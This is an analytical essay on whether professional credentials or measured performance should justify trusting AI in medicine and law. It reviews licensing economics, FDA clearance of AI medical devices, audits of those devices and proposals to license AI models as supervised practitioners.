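# Credentials and Demonstrated Performance as Grounds for Trusting AI in the Professions

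## What credentials and performance tests are meant to show

Anyone in the United States who wants to practise as a doctor or represent clients in court must first get permission from a state authority, which can later withdraw it. This permission is a credential, a formal status that an authorised body grants to a person or product to permit certain work or to vouch for the holder. Hospitals, employers and clients also watch how the work turns out. A hospital may track a surgeon's infection rates, and a company may drop a law firm that keeps missing deadlines. Demonstrated performance means results of this kind, measured on the work itself or on a test meant to represent it.

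AI systems now draft briefs, read scans and suggest diagnoses. They lack the schooling and work history that licensing boards examine, but some score well on the exams that boards use. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, passed a simulated bar exam. The value of such a score depends on what exams and licences establish about people, and on why professions came to rely on them.

### Licences, certificates, clearances and benchmarks

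Licensure is legal permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. Someone who knows as much law as an Ohio lawyer still may not represent clients in Ohio's courts without a licence. A licence also has a scope of practice, meaning the tasks, patients or clients, and degree of independence it allows. Nurse practitioners, for example, may prescribe drugs, but in some states only under an agreement with a doctor.

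Certification attests to a person's skill but doesn't bar uncertified people from doing the same work. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) gave the example of accountancy. In most states at the time, anybody could keep books for a fee, but only people who had passed a particular test could call themselves certified public accountants. Medicine has both licences and certificates. A licensed doctor may lawfully treat heart disease without a specialist board's certificate in cardiology, though a hospital may decline to hire a doctor without that certificate.

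Clearance allows a product to be sold for a stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually clears medical devices through the 510(k) route, which compares a device with one already on the market. Software that flags possible bleeding on a head scan is a typical example.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. One example would be several hundred bar-exam questions with an answer key. Anyone can run a benchmark, and the score alone does not authorize anyone to do anything.

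### Why clients rely on someone else's judgment

*Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1963), gives the classic account of why medicine has licences. A patient cannot try out an operation before buying it, because the product and the act of producing it are the same. Few people have the same severe illness often enough to learn much from experience. The doctor also knows far more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do, and both of them know this. The patient therefore relies on a general belief in the doctor's ability, and strict requirements for entering the profession give that belief some support.

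Clients often cannot judge a professional's work even after it is done. Economists call such services credence goods, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) attribute the difficulty to the expert knowing more than the client about what the client needed. A patient who recovers after a course of antibiotics might have recovered without it. A client who loses a lawsuit may have had a poor lawyer or a weak case. Word of mouth works fairly well for restaurants, but it is a weak check when customers cannot judge what they received.

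Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed how uncertainty about quality can damage a market, and Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, asked whether a minimum standard would repair the damage. As an invented example, suppose 120 practitioners range evenly in quality from 0 to 120. Each could earn as many dollars an hour in other work as their quality score, and clients value an hour of service at one and a half times its quality. Clients cannot tell the practitioners apart, so they pay everyone a fee based on average quality. At first the average is 60 and the fee is $90. Practitioners above 90 then leave for better-paid work, which lowers the average to 45 and the fee to $67.50. More leave, and the cycle repeats until the market collapses, even though every practitioner was worth more to clients than to any other employer.

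If the state excludes anyone below 40, the average among the rest is 80, the fee is $120, and even the best practitioner has no reason to leave. The market then produces a surplus (the value to clients minus what practitioners could have earned elsewhere) of about $3,200 an hour. If the state raises the minimum to 80, the fee rises to $150 but the surplus falls to about $2,000, because the rule excludes people whom clients would have been glad to pay. The 40 practitioners who meet the higher minimum earn $30 an hour more, so they have a motive to ask for it. Leland concluded that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, and that a profession that sets its own standards is likely to set them too high.

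The general version of the model, as described by the blog Healthcare Economist, assumes that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Q is the quality of the best practitioner who stays in the market, R(Q) is what that person could earn elsewhere, and p is the fee, which depends on average quality and the number of practitioners. Without a minimum standard, the market settles where R(Q) = p(Q/2, Q). With a minimum of L, it settles where R(Q) = p((Q + L)/2, Q − L). For a given Q, a higher minimum benefits clients by raising average quality but hurts them by reducing supply. Licensing therefore does the most good when clients care a great deal about quality, demand barely drops as fees rise, and good quality costs little to supply. Medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third.

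The result also depends on the assumption that better practitioners have better-paid alternatives. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that if better suppliers instead have lower opportunity costs, the market need not undersupply quality, and licensing is not always desirable.

### The case against licences

Friedman accepted that the case for licensing is stronger in medicine than in most occupations, but still opposed licensing physicians. Members of a trade care much more about its rules than any one customer does, so they usually get the rules they want and then staff the board that applies them. Friedman argued that the American Medical Association controlled entry to medicine through its power to approve medical schools. As evidence that quality was not the real motive, Friedman pointed out that the United States admitted the same number of foreign-trained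 physicians in the five years after 1933 as in the five years before, although professionals were leaving Germany and Austria in large numbers.

Friedman proposed certification as an alternative to licensing. Clients who know too little to pick a good doctor could learn which doctors have passed a test, then choose for themselves. If certified doctors charged too much, clients could go to uncertified ones, which would limit the damage a self-interested profession can do. The only argument for licensing that Friedman found appealing was that it can prevent harm to third parties, as when an incompetent doctor lets an epidemic start.

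Arrow explained the same institutions differently. He granted that doctors surely gain from restricted entry, but argued that they could not have won it without public pressure, which came from patients' uncertainty. He thought the choice between licensing, certifying and doing nothing should depend on how hard it is for consumers to choose unaided and how bad their mistakes would be. That criterion supports licences for surgery much more strongly than licences for minor tasks. Arrow also noted that under an all-or-nothing licence, expensive doctors spend time on work that needs only a fraction of their training.

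The best recent measurements of licensing's effects come from occupations that some US states license and others do not. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compared workers across states and occupations, including dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Moving an occupation from fully unlicensed to fully licensed raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. Clients valued licensed workers more, which offset 80 percent of the price increase, but the occupation's total surplus still fell by about 12 percent. Workers bore most of that loss because higher pay made up for only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training.

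As Kleiner and Soltas stress, these figures provide little evidence about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolated to universally licensed occupations, they estimated that a licence raises what clients are willing to pay by 50 percent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. That estimate deserves the usual caution because it projects from electricians and opticians to surgeons.

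Berk and van Binsbergen, in *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions*, object even to minimum standards that work as intended, because they reduce the supply of skill. Fees are already lower to reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan, as Berk explained to Stanford GSB (2018), and removing charlatans reduces competition and raises prices. Lower fees compensate clients on average, but they do much less for a patient whom a charlatan permanently injures.

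### What a human licence contains

Credentials and performance are hard to separate in practice. A bar exam is a performance test, and passing it leads to a credential. Performance tests can also depend on credentials, since researchers usually ask licensed doctors to decide which answers on a medical benchmark are correct.

A licensing authority considers several kinds of evidence besides the exam, and it keeps some power over professionals after licensing them.

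| Part of the bundle | Doctors in the United States | Lawyers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Medical degree | Law degree, in most states |
| Exam | US Medical Licensing Examination, in three steps | Bar exam, plus an ethics exam in most states |
| Supervised practice | Residency, for at least a year in most cases | None in most states |
| Character check | Criminal record and disciplinary history | "Character and fitness" inquiry |
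| Insurance | Some states and most hospitals require it | Few states require it |
| Discipline | Medical board can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence | State's highest court can suspend or disbar |

Some states accept other evidence in place of the bar exam. Wisconsin admits graduates of its two law schools to practice without the exam, and Oregon now lets law graduates qualify with a portfolio of supervised legal work.

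Credentials and professional discipline give the least assurance about whether practitioners stay competent over time. Arrow relayed a remark by the economist Reuben Kessel that entry requirements "merely guarantee training, not continued good performance" as medical technology changes. Discipline is supposed to cover the later years, but a board usually acts only after someone complains, and clients who cannot judge the work are poorly placed to do so.

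### From the exam to the job

An exam covers a small part of a job. Bar exam candidates answer multiple-choice questions about contract law and write about invented disputes, but nobody watches them interview a frightened client. An examiner who licenses a candidate based on the score makes three inferences. The first is that a candidate who answered these questions well would probably do well on others like them. The second is that doing well on such questions shows legal knowledge and reasoning, provided that the exam has construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The third is that a person with that knowledge and the ordinary abilities of an educated adult will serve clients competently.

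Much depends on that last step, and the exam hardly tests it. The examiner assumes that someone who can analyse a fictional lease will also notice when a real one is missing a page, ask the client for it, remember the answer next week and recognise a question beyond their competence. For people this assumption is mostly safe, because those abilities tend to develop before legal knowledge or along with it. In medicine, the years of supervised practice also give someone a chance to spot the exceptions.

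Passing a professional exam may show less about an AI system than about a person. Its developers may have trained it on the exam questions or close copies of them, in which case a high score partly reflects recall. Its abilities may also be uneven in ways that a person's seldom are, so that it solves a hard diagnostic puzzle and then overlooks a drug on the patient's list. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, but real clients leave some out, and a system that reasons well from complete facts may not ask for the missing ones. A company can also replace the model behind a product overnight, so the model in use may not be the one that was tested. Finally, if ten thousand lawyers use the same model, it may make the same mistake for all of them, whereas lawyers working without it would make different mistakes.

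In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that institutions have long relied on competent-looking output as a sign of real competence, and that AI makes this sign unreliable because it reduces the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of checking it. The paper is an opinion essay without measurements, so it doesn't show how large the risk is for any particular system or task.

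An examiner can test an AI system more thoroughly than a human candidate by giving it thousands of cases, varying one detail at a time and repeating the cases after every update. If someone built such a test, it could sample far more of a lawyer's work than a bar exam does.

Generalization and distribution shift describe how widely a test result applies. Generalization is how well a system performs on cases that weren't used to build or tune it. A program tuned on one hospital's chest X-rays has generalized to new patients there if it reads their X-rays accurately. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to develop or test a system and the cases it is later used on. Installing the same program at a second hospital with older scanners and sicker patients would create a distribution shift.

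Good results also don't establish who is accountable when something goes wrong. Accountability exists when an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, can face sanctions for it and must compensate those it harms. A client can sue a lawyer who misses a filing deadline, and the state can discipline the lawyer. If an unsupervised program misses the deadline, the client first has to work out whether anyone is responsible.

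### Four grounds for trust

People who would let AI do professional work disagree about what should justify it. Some would treat the AI system as a product, which a regulator clears for a stated use based on evidence from its maker. Others would license the system much as a state licenses a practitioner, with exams, a supervised period, a limited scope and the possibility of losing the licence. A third group would decide by measured performance, whatever the system's formal status. A fourth would leave the credential with a licensed human, who uses the AI system and is responsible for what it produces.

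## Clearing AI tools as medical devices

American regulators already treat much medical AI as a product. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, explains that under federal law an AI tool is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The FDA mostly does not regulate software for scheduling, billing and general wellness. It publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, the earliest from 1995. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, counted 1,614 entries after the update of September 4, 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and cautions that the list is incomplete.

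### The case for treating AI as a product

A clearance covers a stated use, and the maker can test the tool directly on that use, whereas a bar exam gives only indirect evidence about work with real clients. For example, a company that wants to sell software for spotting bleeding on head scans can run it on several hundred scans with known diagnoses, and the FDA can check whether those scans resemble the ones hospitals will use it on. Uneven ability also matters less, because the company has no permission to sell the software for other tasks it may do badly, such as taking a patient's history.

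The FDA sees this evidence before hospitals buy the tool, including data that the company would never publish. Few hospitals could do this review themselves. The tool is also partly a credence good, because a hospital that installs a bleed detector may never learn how many bleeds it missed. One competent review can serve every buyer in the country.

Makers also have duties after the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists those that apply to all devices, such as registering with the FDA, running a quality system and reporting adverse events. Doctors, by contrast, seldom have to report their own clinical mistakes to a medical board. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm, although makers start almost all recalls themselves. When a device fails, there is a named company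 to sue, but how easily patients can do so depends on the device's regulatory route to market.

AdvaMed (2025), the device industry's trade association, argues that this combination of review before sale and oversight afterwards keeps AI devices safe and effective throughout their life cycle. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reports that when the FDA's list of AI devices held 950 entries, the agency said that all of them had met its requirements and that its reviewers had evaluated whether their studies were diverse enough for the intended use.

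### Three routes to market

The FDA requires more proof from makers of riskier devices. It assigns each device to Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high), and has put most AI tools so far in Class II.

Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route. The maker picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and must show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the maker must supply test data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data can come entirely from stored images or laboratory tests, since the route doesn't require a clinical study.

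The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, usually with special requirements for later products of that type. The device can serve as a predicate for those products.

Premarket approval is for Class III devices. It is the most demanding route and the closest to how the FDA approves drugs, because the maker has to produce clinical evidence.

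Very few medical AI devices have come through the harder routes, De Novo and premarket approval. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list as of August 2024. Of these, 877 (97.1 percent) came through 510(k), which means the FDA decided that each was about as good as something already on sale. Another 22 came through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

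That is reassuring only if the older device was good. Quality could also slip along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first bleed detector finds 92 of every 100 bleeds, and the FDA accepts any successor that comes within two percentage points of its predicate. The sixth detector in the chain could then find only 82, even though every device passed its comparison. The special requirements for a device type can prevent this if they set a minimum level of performance. But Windecker and colleagues point out that the rules don't prevent a maker from choosing a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate.

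### Planned changes and exempt software

The FDA reviews a medical device on the assumption that it will change little afterward. A maker that wants to change it significantly generally has to file again, which is awkward for software that its developers could improve every month. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan. In its original submission, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. A maker of chest X-ray software might plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner, test the new version on X-rays not used in training, and release it only if it still detects at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs.

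Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025. They partly address the worry that a company can swap the model behind a product overnight. But they only help with changes that the maker foresees and controls, and a company that builds its product on another firm's language model may neither foresee nor control changes to that model.

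Some software that influences treatment needs no clearance. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, make its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them.

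Under FDA guidance from 2026, one discrete test result can count as medical information, but continuous or repeated measurements count as a pattern or signal, as the National Law Review explains. A program that comments on a single blood glucose result may be exempt, while one that interprets a glucose sensor's continuous readings is not. The FDA also said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers just one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent approach in such cases as somewhat deregulatory.

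The exemption relies on the professional, rather than the regulator, as the safeguard, so it doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. General-purpose chatbots usually avoid device rules because their makers don't claim that they diagnose or treat anything, even though many people ask them about symptoms such as chest pain. Two programs with identical abilities can therefore face different rules because their makers describe them differently. Basing review on a stated use works well for a bleed detector, but is poorly suited to a system whose users decide what to use it for.

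### What audits of cleared devices have found

Outsiders can't see what makers submit to the FDA, so most audits rely on the summaries the agency publishes. Windecker and colleagues checked whether the summary for each of the 903 devices reported a clinical performance study. Of the summaries, 505 (55.9 percent) did, 218 (24.1 percent) stated that no such study had taken place, and the other 180 were unclear.

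Even when a device had been studied, the public often learned little about the study. Summaries for 259 of the 505 studied devices didn't specify the design. Another 193 devices had retrospective studies, meaning that researchers ran the device on existing records, 41 had prospective studies without randomisation, and 12 had randomised trials. Only 145 had separate information for men and women, and 117 had information by age. Just over a third had a reported sensitivity, which is the share of people with a condition whom the device correctly flags. The FDA may well evaluate the diversity of these studies, as it says, but a hospital with mostly elderly patients usually can't check whether a device was tested on people of that age.

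Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found similar gaps for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. About 47 percent of the summaries gave no study design, and 95.5 percent gave no demographic information. They also found reports of 489 adverse events involving 36 devices. Nearly all were malfunctions, but 30 were injuries and one was a death. These numbers are small for 691 devices, but such reports are much more likely to record a frozen screen than a wrong answer. If software misses a small tumour and the radiologist relying on it misses it too, probably nobody files a report.

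Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and co-authors examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised through November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recall events. The American Hospital Association summarised the results in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Dai said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Publicly traded companies made about 53 percent of the devices on the market but accounted for more than 90 percent of recall events. The researchers suggest that investors may be pushing these companies to launch early, and they call for further study.

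The counts that Windecker and colleagues published allow a rough check of whether the lack of testing caused the recalls. Makers had recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a reported clinical study, against 7.8 percent of those whose summaries stated that there had been none. But they had also recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with physical equipment, compared with 2.1 percent of those that were software alone. Equipment can break in ways that no accuracy study would reveal, so the mix of products may explain much of the gap. A recall can also mean a software fix, with the device staying in use. The timing of the recalls is more informative than the totals, because so many failures surfaced within a year that a few months of supervised use before general sale might have caught some of them.

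The harshest audit is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026). For every AI device authorised up to December 5, 2025, they followed links from the FDA's 510(k) summaries to a public trial registry and ran automated searches for published studies. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5 percent) had a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and twelve had led to a peer-reviewed paper.

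The three trials in the title are those whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life. Of the other trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in, and three measured effects on workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. The search probably missed some trials, particularly those that began after clearance, because the summaries would not link to them. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes, they would make up only about 2 percent of the total.

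Defenders of clearance can fairly answer that evidence may exist even when it isn't public, because FDA reviewers read the maker's full submission, most of which stays confidential. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove weak oversight, since the agency also has non-public ways of monitoring devices. This reply has less force for the 218 devices that, according to their summaries, had no clinical performance study. It also does little to help a hospital choose between two products, because the hospital can't read the confidential submissions.

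Not every tool needs a trial of patient outcomes. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber plays a small part in a patient's care, so a trial would need an enormous number of patients to detect any effect on deaths. Many blood tests also reach the market on evidence of accuracy. Relying on such evidence is reasonable when doctors already know how to act on a correct result and know that doing so helps.

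Accuracy isn't enough to show that a tool helps patients when it changes who gets treated. Software that finds more small tumours may lead to needless surgery on some that would never have caused trouble. A tool that moves urgent scans to the top of the list helps only if the radiologist opens them sooner, which stored images can't show. Abulibdeh and colleagues treat all 1,357 devices alike, so their headline figure overstates the problem. A better audit would count only the devices whose value depends on how doctors and patients respond, but nobody has published one yet.

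The FDA has conceded part of the critics' argument. Medical Device Network reported in 2025 that makers mostly evaluate their AI devices with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which, according to the agency, aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images, fits the product model less well than older software, whose makers could test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA wrote that the range of both for generative devices "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

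As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Innolitics, a firm that prepares device submissions, disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), pointing to an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the outcome. The two sources seem to disagree about whether a conversational layer is enough to make something a generative AI device. The FDA has also given a patient-facing generative product from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale.

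On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a change of policy, and left open whether the approaches in it would need new legal powers.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. The first is what the software does. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: giving information that doesn't direct anyone to act, giving information that does, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reports examples from the paper, some of which fit in a small grid.

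| What the software does | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A maker can't lower an AI tool's risk by choosing softer words. Advice may become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids terms such as "recommend", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. The FDA would also consider whole conversations, because a chat can start with general facts and end with instructions. Software for patients may rank as riskier than the same software for doctors, since patients are less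 able to spot a mistake. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

Before sale, the maker would test the finished device, including its instructions, safeguards and interface, and not just the underlying foundation model (the large general-purpose model that many products share). The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes two stages, starting with benchmarking, which would cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability, with extra tests for devices that carry out multi-step tasks. Testers would check whether the device recognises an emergency as a conversation unfolds, asks follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis, adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and gives consistent answers when a question is rephrased. They would also try to manipulate it into exceeding its permitted role, and would mark it down if it refused too much.

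Good benchmark results may not survive contact with real users, so the FDA would then ask for clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow" deployment, in which it runs alongside real care but nobody treating the patient sees its output
- consultations with trained actors
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device

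Many medical questions have no single right answer, and the FDA asks what a device should be compared with in such cases. The comparison could be with a panel of qualified clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care the patient would otherwise have received. This choice could decide whether a product reaches the market, because a chatbot that gives worse advice than a panel of specialists might still be much better than waiting three months to see a specialist.

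Lenz, who advises on device regulation, thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for testing that makers already do. She sees a bigger gap in an earlier step, writing the design requirements from which makers are supposed to derive their pass marks. The FDA doesn't discuss how to write these requirements for software whose outputs vary.

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The maker would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changed. Independent clinicians would review samples of real conversations, and statistical checks would test for declining performance as patients or software changed.

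Innolitics argues strongly for this trade, saying that a study before sale measures one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The argument has merit, though it comes from a company whose clients would save money. The first patients would bear the extra risk, and the recall figures suggest that many faults appear in the first year. Monitoring protects these patients only if someone reads the results and can quickly switch the product off. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to go through with it, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority.

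The FDA also warns that companies building on another developer's model may know little about how the developer trained it and may not hear about updates in advance. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer could give the FDA a confidential "master file" describing the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and any promise to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

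The scheme is voluntary, which is its weak point. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a company that sells its model to every industry may not want to reveal trade secrets for the sake of one. A file wouldn't prevent a disruptive update either, so the FDA also asks what contracts and technical controls a device maker could use to detect and respond to such changes.

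The law firm Covington & Burling points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions count as devices, how the two axes relate to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Formal policy may be months or years away. After the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, it took years to issue the main guidance and made policy through individual decisions in the meantime.

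### How commenters responded

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. It drew more than 500 responses, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for these devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because they say a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This argument is persuasive for faults that only the maker could find, such as an update that subtly alters dosing advice, but less so when a hospital uses the tool on patients for whom the maker never intended it.

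Business groups worry more about where the FDA will set regulatory boundaries. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes as a guide to managing risk and gathering evidence but opposes using them as an unofficial new classification system. It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and warns that if a small difference in description leads to a large difference in requirements, companies will design their products around the boundary instead of the risk.

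The Chamber doesn't want the FDA to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it. As it fairly points out, software that gathers information for a patient to discuss at the next appointment is much less dangerous than software that recommends changing a medicine today. But the FDA's concern applies to the second kind of software, where a patient acts on a wrong answer that no professional has checked.

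The debate over whether the FDA needs new powers began earlier. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported after an earlier round of comments that AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

The 2026 paper adds a disagreement about what kind of thing the FDA is evaluating. The agency says its approach takes inspiration from how the medical profession evaluates and credentials clinicians, and it refers to a device's "competency". The Chamber objects to that word because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather makers prove that a device can do particular tasks, such as collecting relevant information from a patient or recognising when to call for help. According to the Congressional Research Service, others would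 go much further than the FDA and regulate generative AI more like a health care provider than a device.

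## Licensing an AI system as a practitioner

A doctor's licence covers many kinds of work, so a doctor doesn't need separate approval to treat a rash and to adjust a blood pressure drug. Some health policy researchers would regulate general-purpose AI models in a similar way, because doctors and patients use one model for many tasks.

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025) set out this proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine. They accept that device rules suit narrow tools, which make up most of the AI products the FDA has cleared, but argue that the rules fit generative models poorly. Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*, explains that developers keep changing these models and that one model might interpret a CT scan, work out a dose and counsel the patient. A generative tool may also combine one company's model with another's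 extra training and a third's plug-ins, so no single manufacturer controls it.

Many tools also go through no device review. The makers of nearly all AI platforms for doctors classify them as decision support software, some of which Congress exempted from device review in 2016, according to a Medscape report that Awesome Capital reposted as *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026). Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, called this unsustainable in the report when so many clinicians already use the tools.

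Bressman and colleagues see a precedent for licensing AI in the late 19th century. They compare today's concerns about AI systems that invent facts or get worse over time with that era's worries about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors. They model AI licensing most closely on that of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who practise under a doctor's supervision or in collaboration with one.

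### From exams to discipline

Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, has published the proposal's comparison of human and AI licences. Suppose a developer wants its model to recommend antibiotic doses for hospital patients. The model would first take "AI national board examinations", which are technical tests of each ability it needs. One test might check whether the model lowers the dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The model would then enter an AI "residency", a supervised pilot at a health system accredited for the purpose.

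If the model did well, it would receive a licence defining its scope of practice and how closely a clinician must supervise each function. The model might be allowed to recommend doses for adults but not newborns, and to suggest orders but not place them.

A hospital would still decide for itself what the model may do, much as it decides which operations a licensed surgeon may perform. Its AI committee could permit less than the licence allows, track local results, and switch the model off if those results fell below a set standard. Every year the developer would retest each ability on updated benchmarks and report on the model's clinical performance.

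A board would also handle complaints. It could put the model on probation, require a fix or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it would list disciplined models in a public database. For high-risk functions, or under a restricted licence, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm. Developers would become liable as their models gained independence in lower-risk work. Developers would therefore be least liable for high-risk functions, where mistakes are most harmful, and this is fair only if the supervising clinician can realistically catch those mistakes.

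Ideally, a new federal digital licensing board would run the scheme. Existing bodies could share the work. The FDA could assess models before release so that developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline, and a federal body could keep their standards consistent.

The exam no longer distinguishes this proposal much from device regulation. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes the benchmarking in the FDA's August discussion paper as the equivalent of a board exam. The larger differences come after the exam, in the hospital's own decision and the board's disciplinary powers. Bressman told Medscape that stronger oversight after release was perhaps the most important part, and that this was "not the strength of the FDA".

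### The example of a rural clinic

Bressman and colleagues thought that independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch". Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed their approach in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026) but wrote mainly about systems that plan and carry out care without a person directing each step.

Their reason is the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI in an interview that AI can help existing clinicians see more patients, but that this can't close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians and may worsen burnout. Only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would add capacity.

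Bergman gave the example of a rural, federally supported health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. To provide primary care there, a model would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. This is stricter than the rule for people, since most candidates who score below the median still pass. The requirement leaves open how well such scores predict clinical work.

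The model would next work in the clinic under the supervision of human clinicians, who would review cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. It would then receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting, which might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two unless renewed. A patient who now waits weeks or drives for hours could have an online visit with the model. The visit might resolve some routine problems, and the model would pass anything serious or outside its scope to a human.

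The number of patients required matters a great deal. If clinicians review 1,000 visits and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, a service with 100,000 visits a year would have 300 dangerous errors annually. A few hundred cases might reassure a supervisor about a young doctor, but they would be too few for a widely used model. However, developers can collect cases from many clinics at once, so a larger trial need not take longer than a residency.

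The example also shows a problem with the argument about shortages, because a clinic without doctors would still need one, perhaps working remotely, to approve each prescription and take over the serious cases. Under the licence Bergman describes, the model would save that doctor time but not replace them. Replacing the doctor would require a broader licence, and results under the narrow one would have to justify granting it.

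Bergman and co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by fees from developers. States would have to accept the office's certificates of competence but would keep control of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement, so a state could still allow a certified model to do very little.

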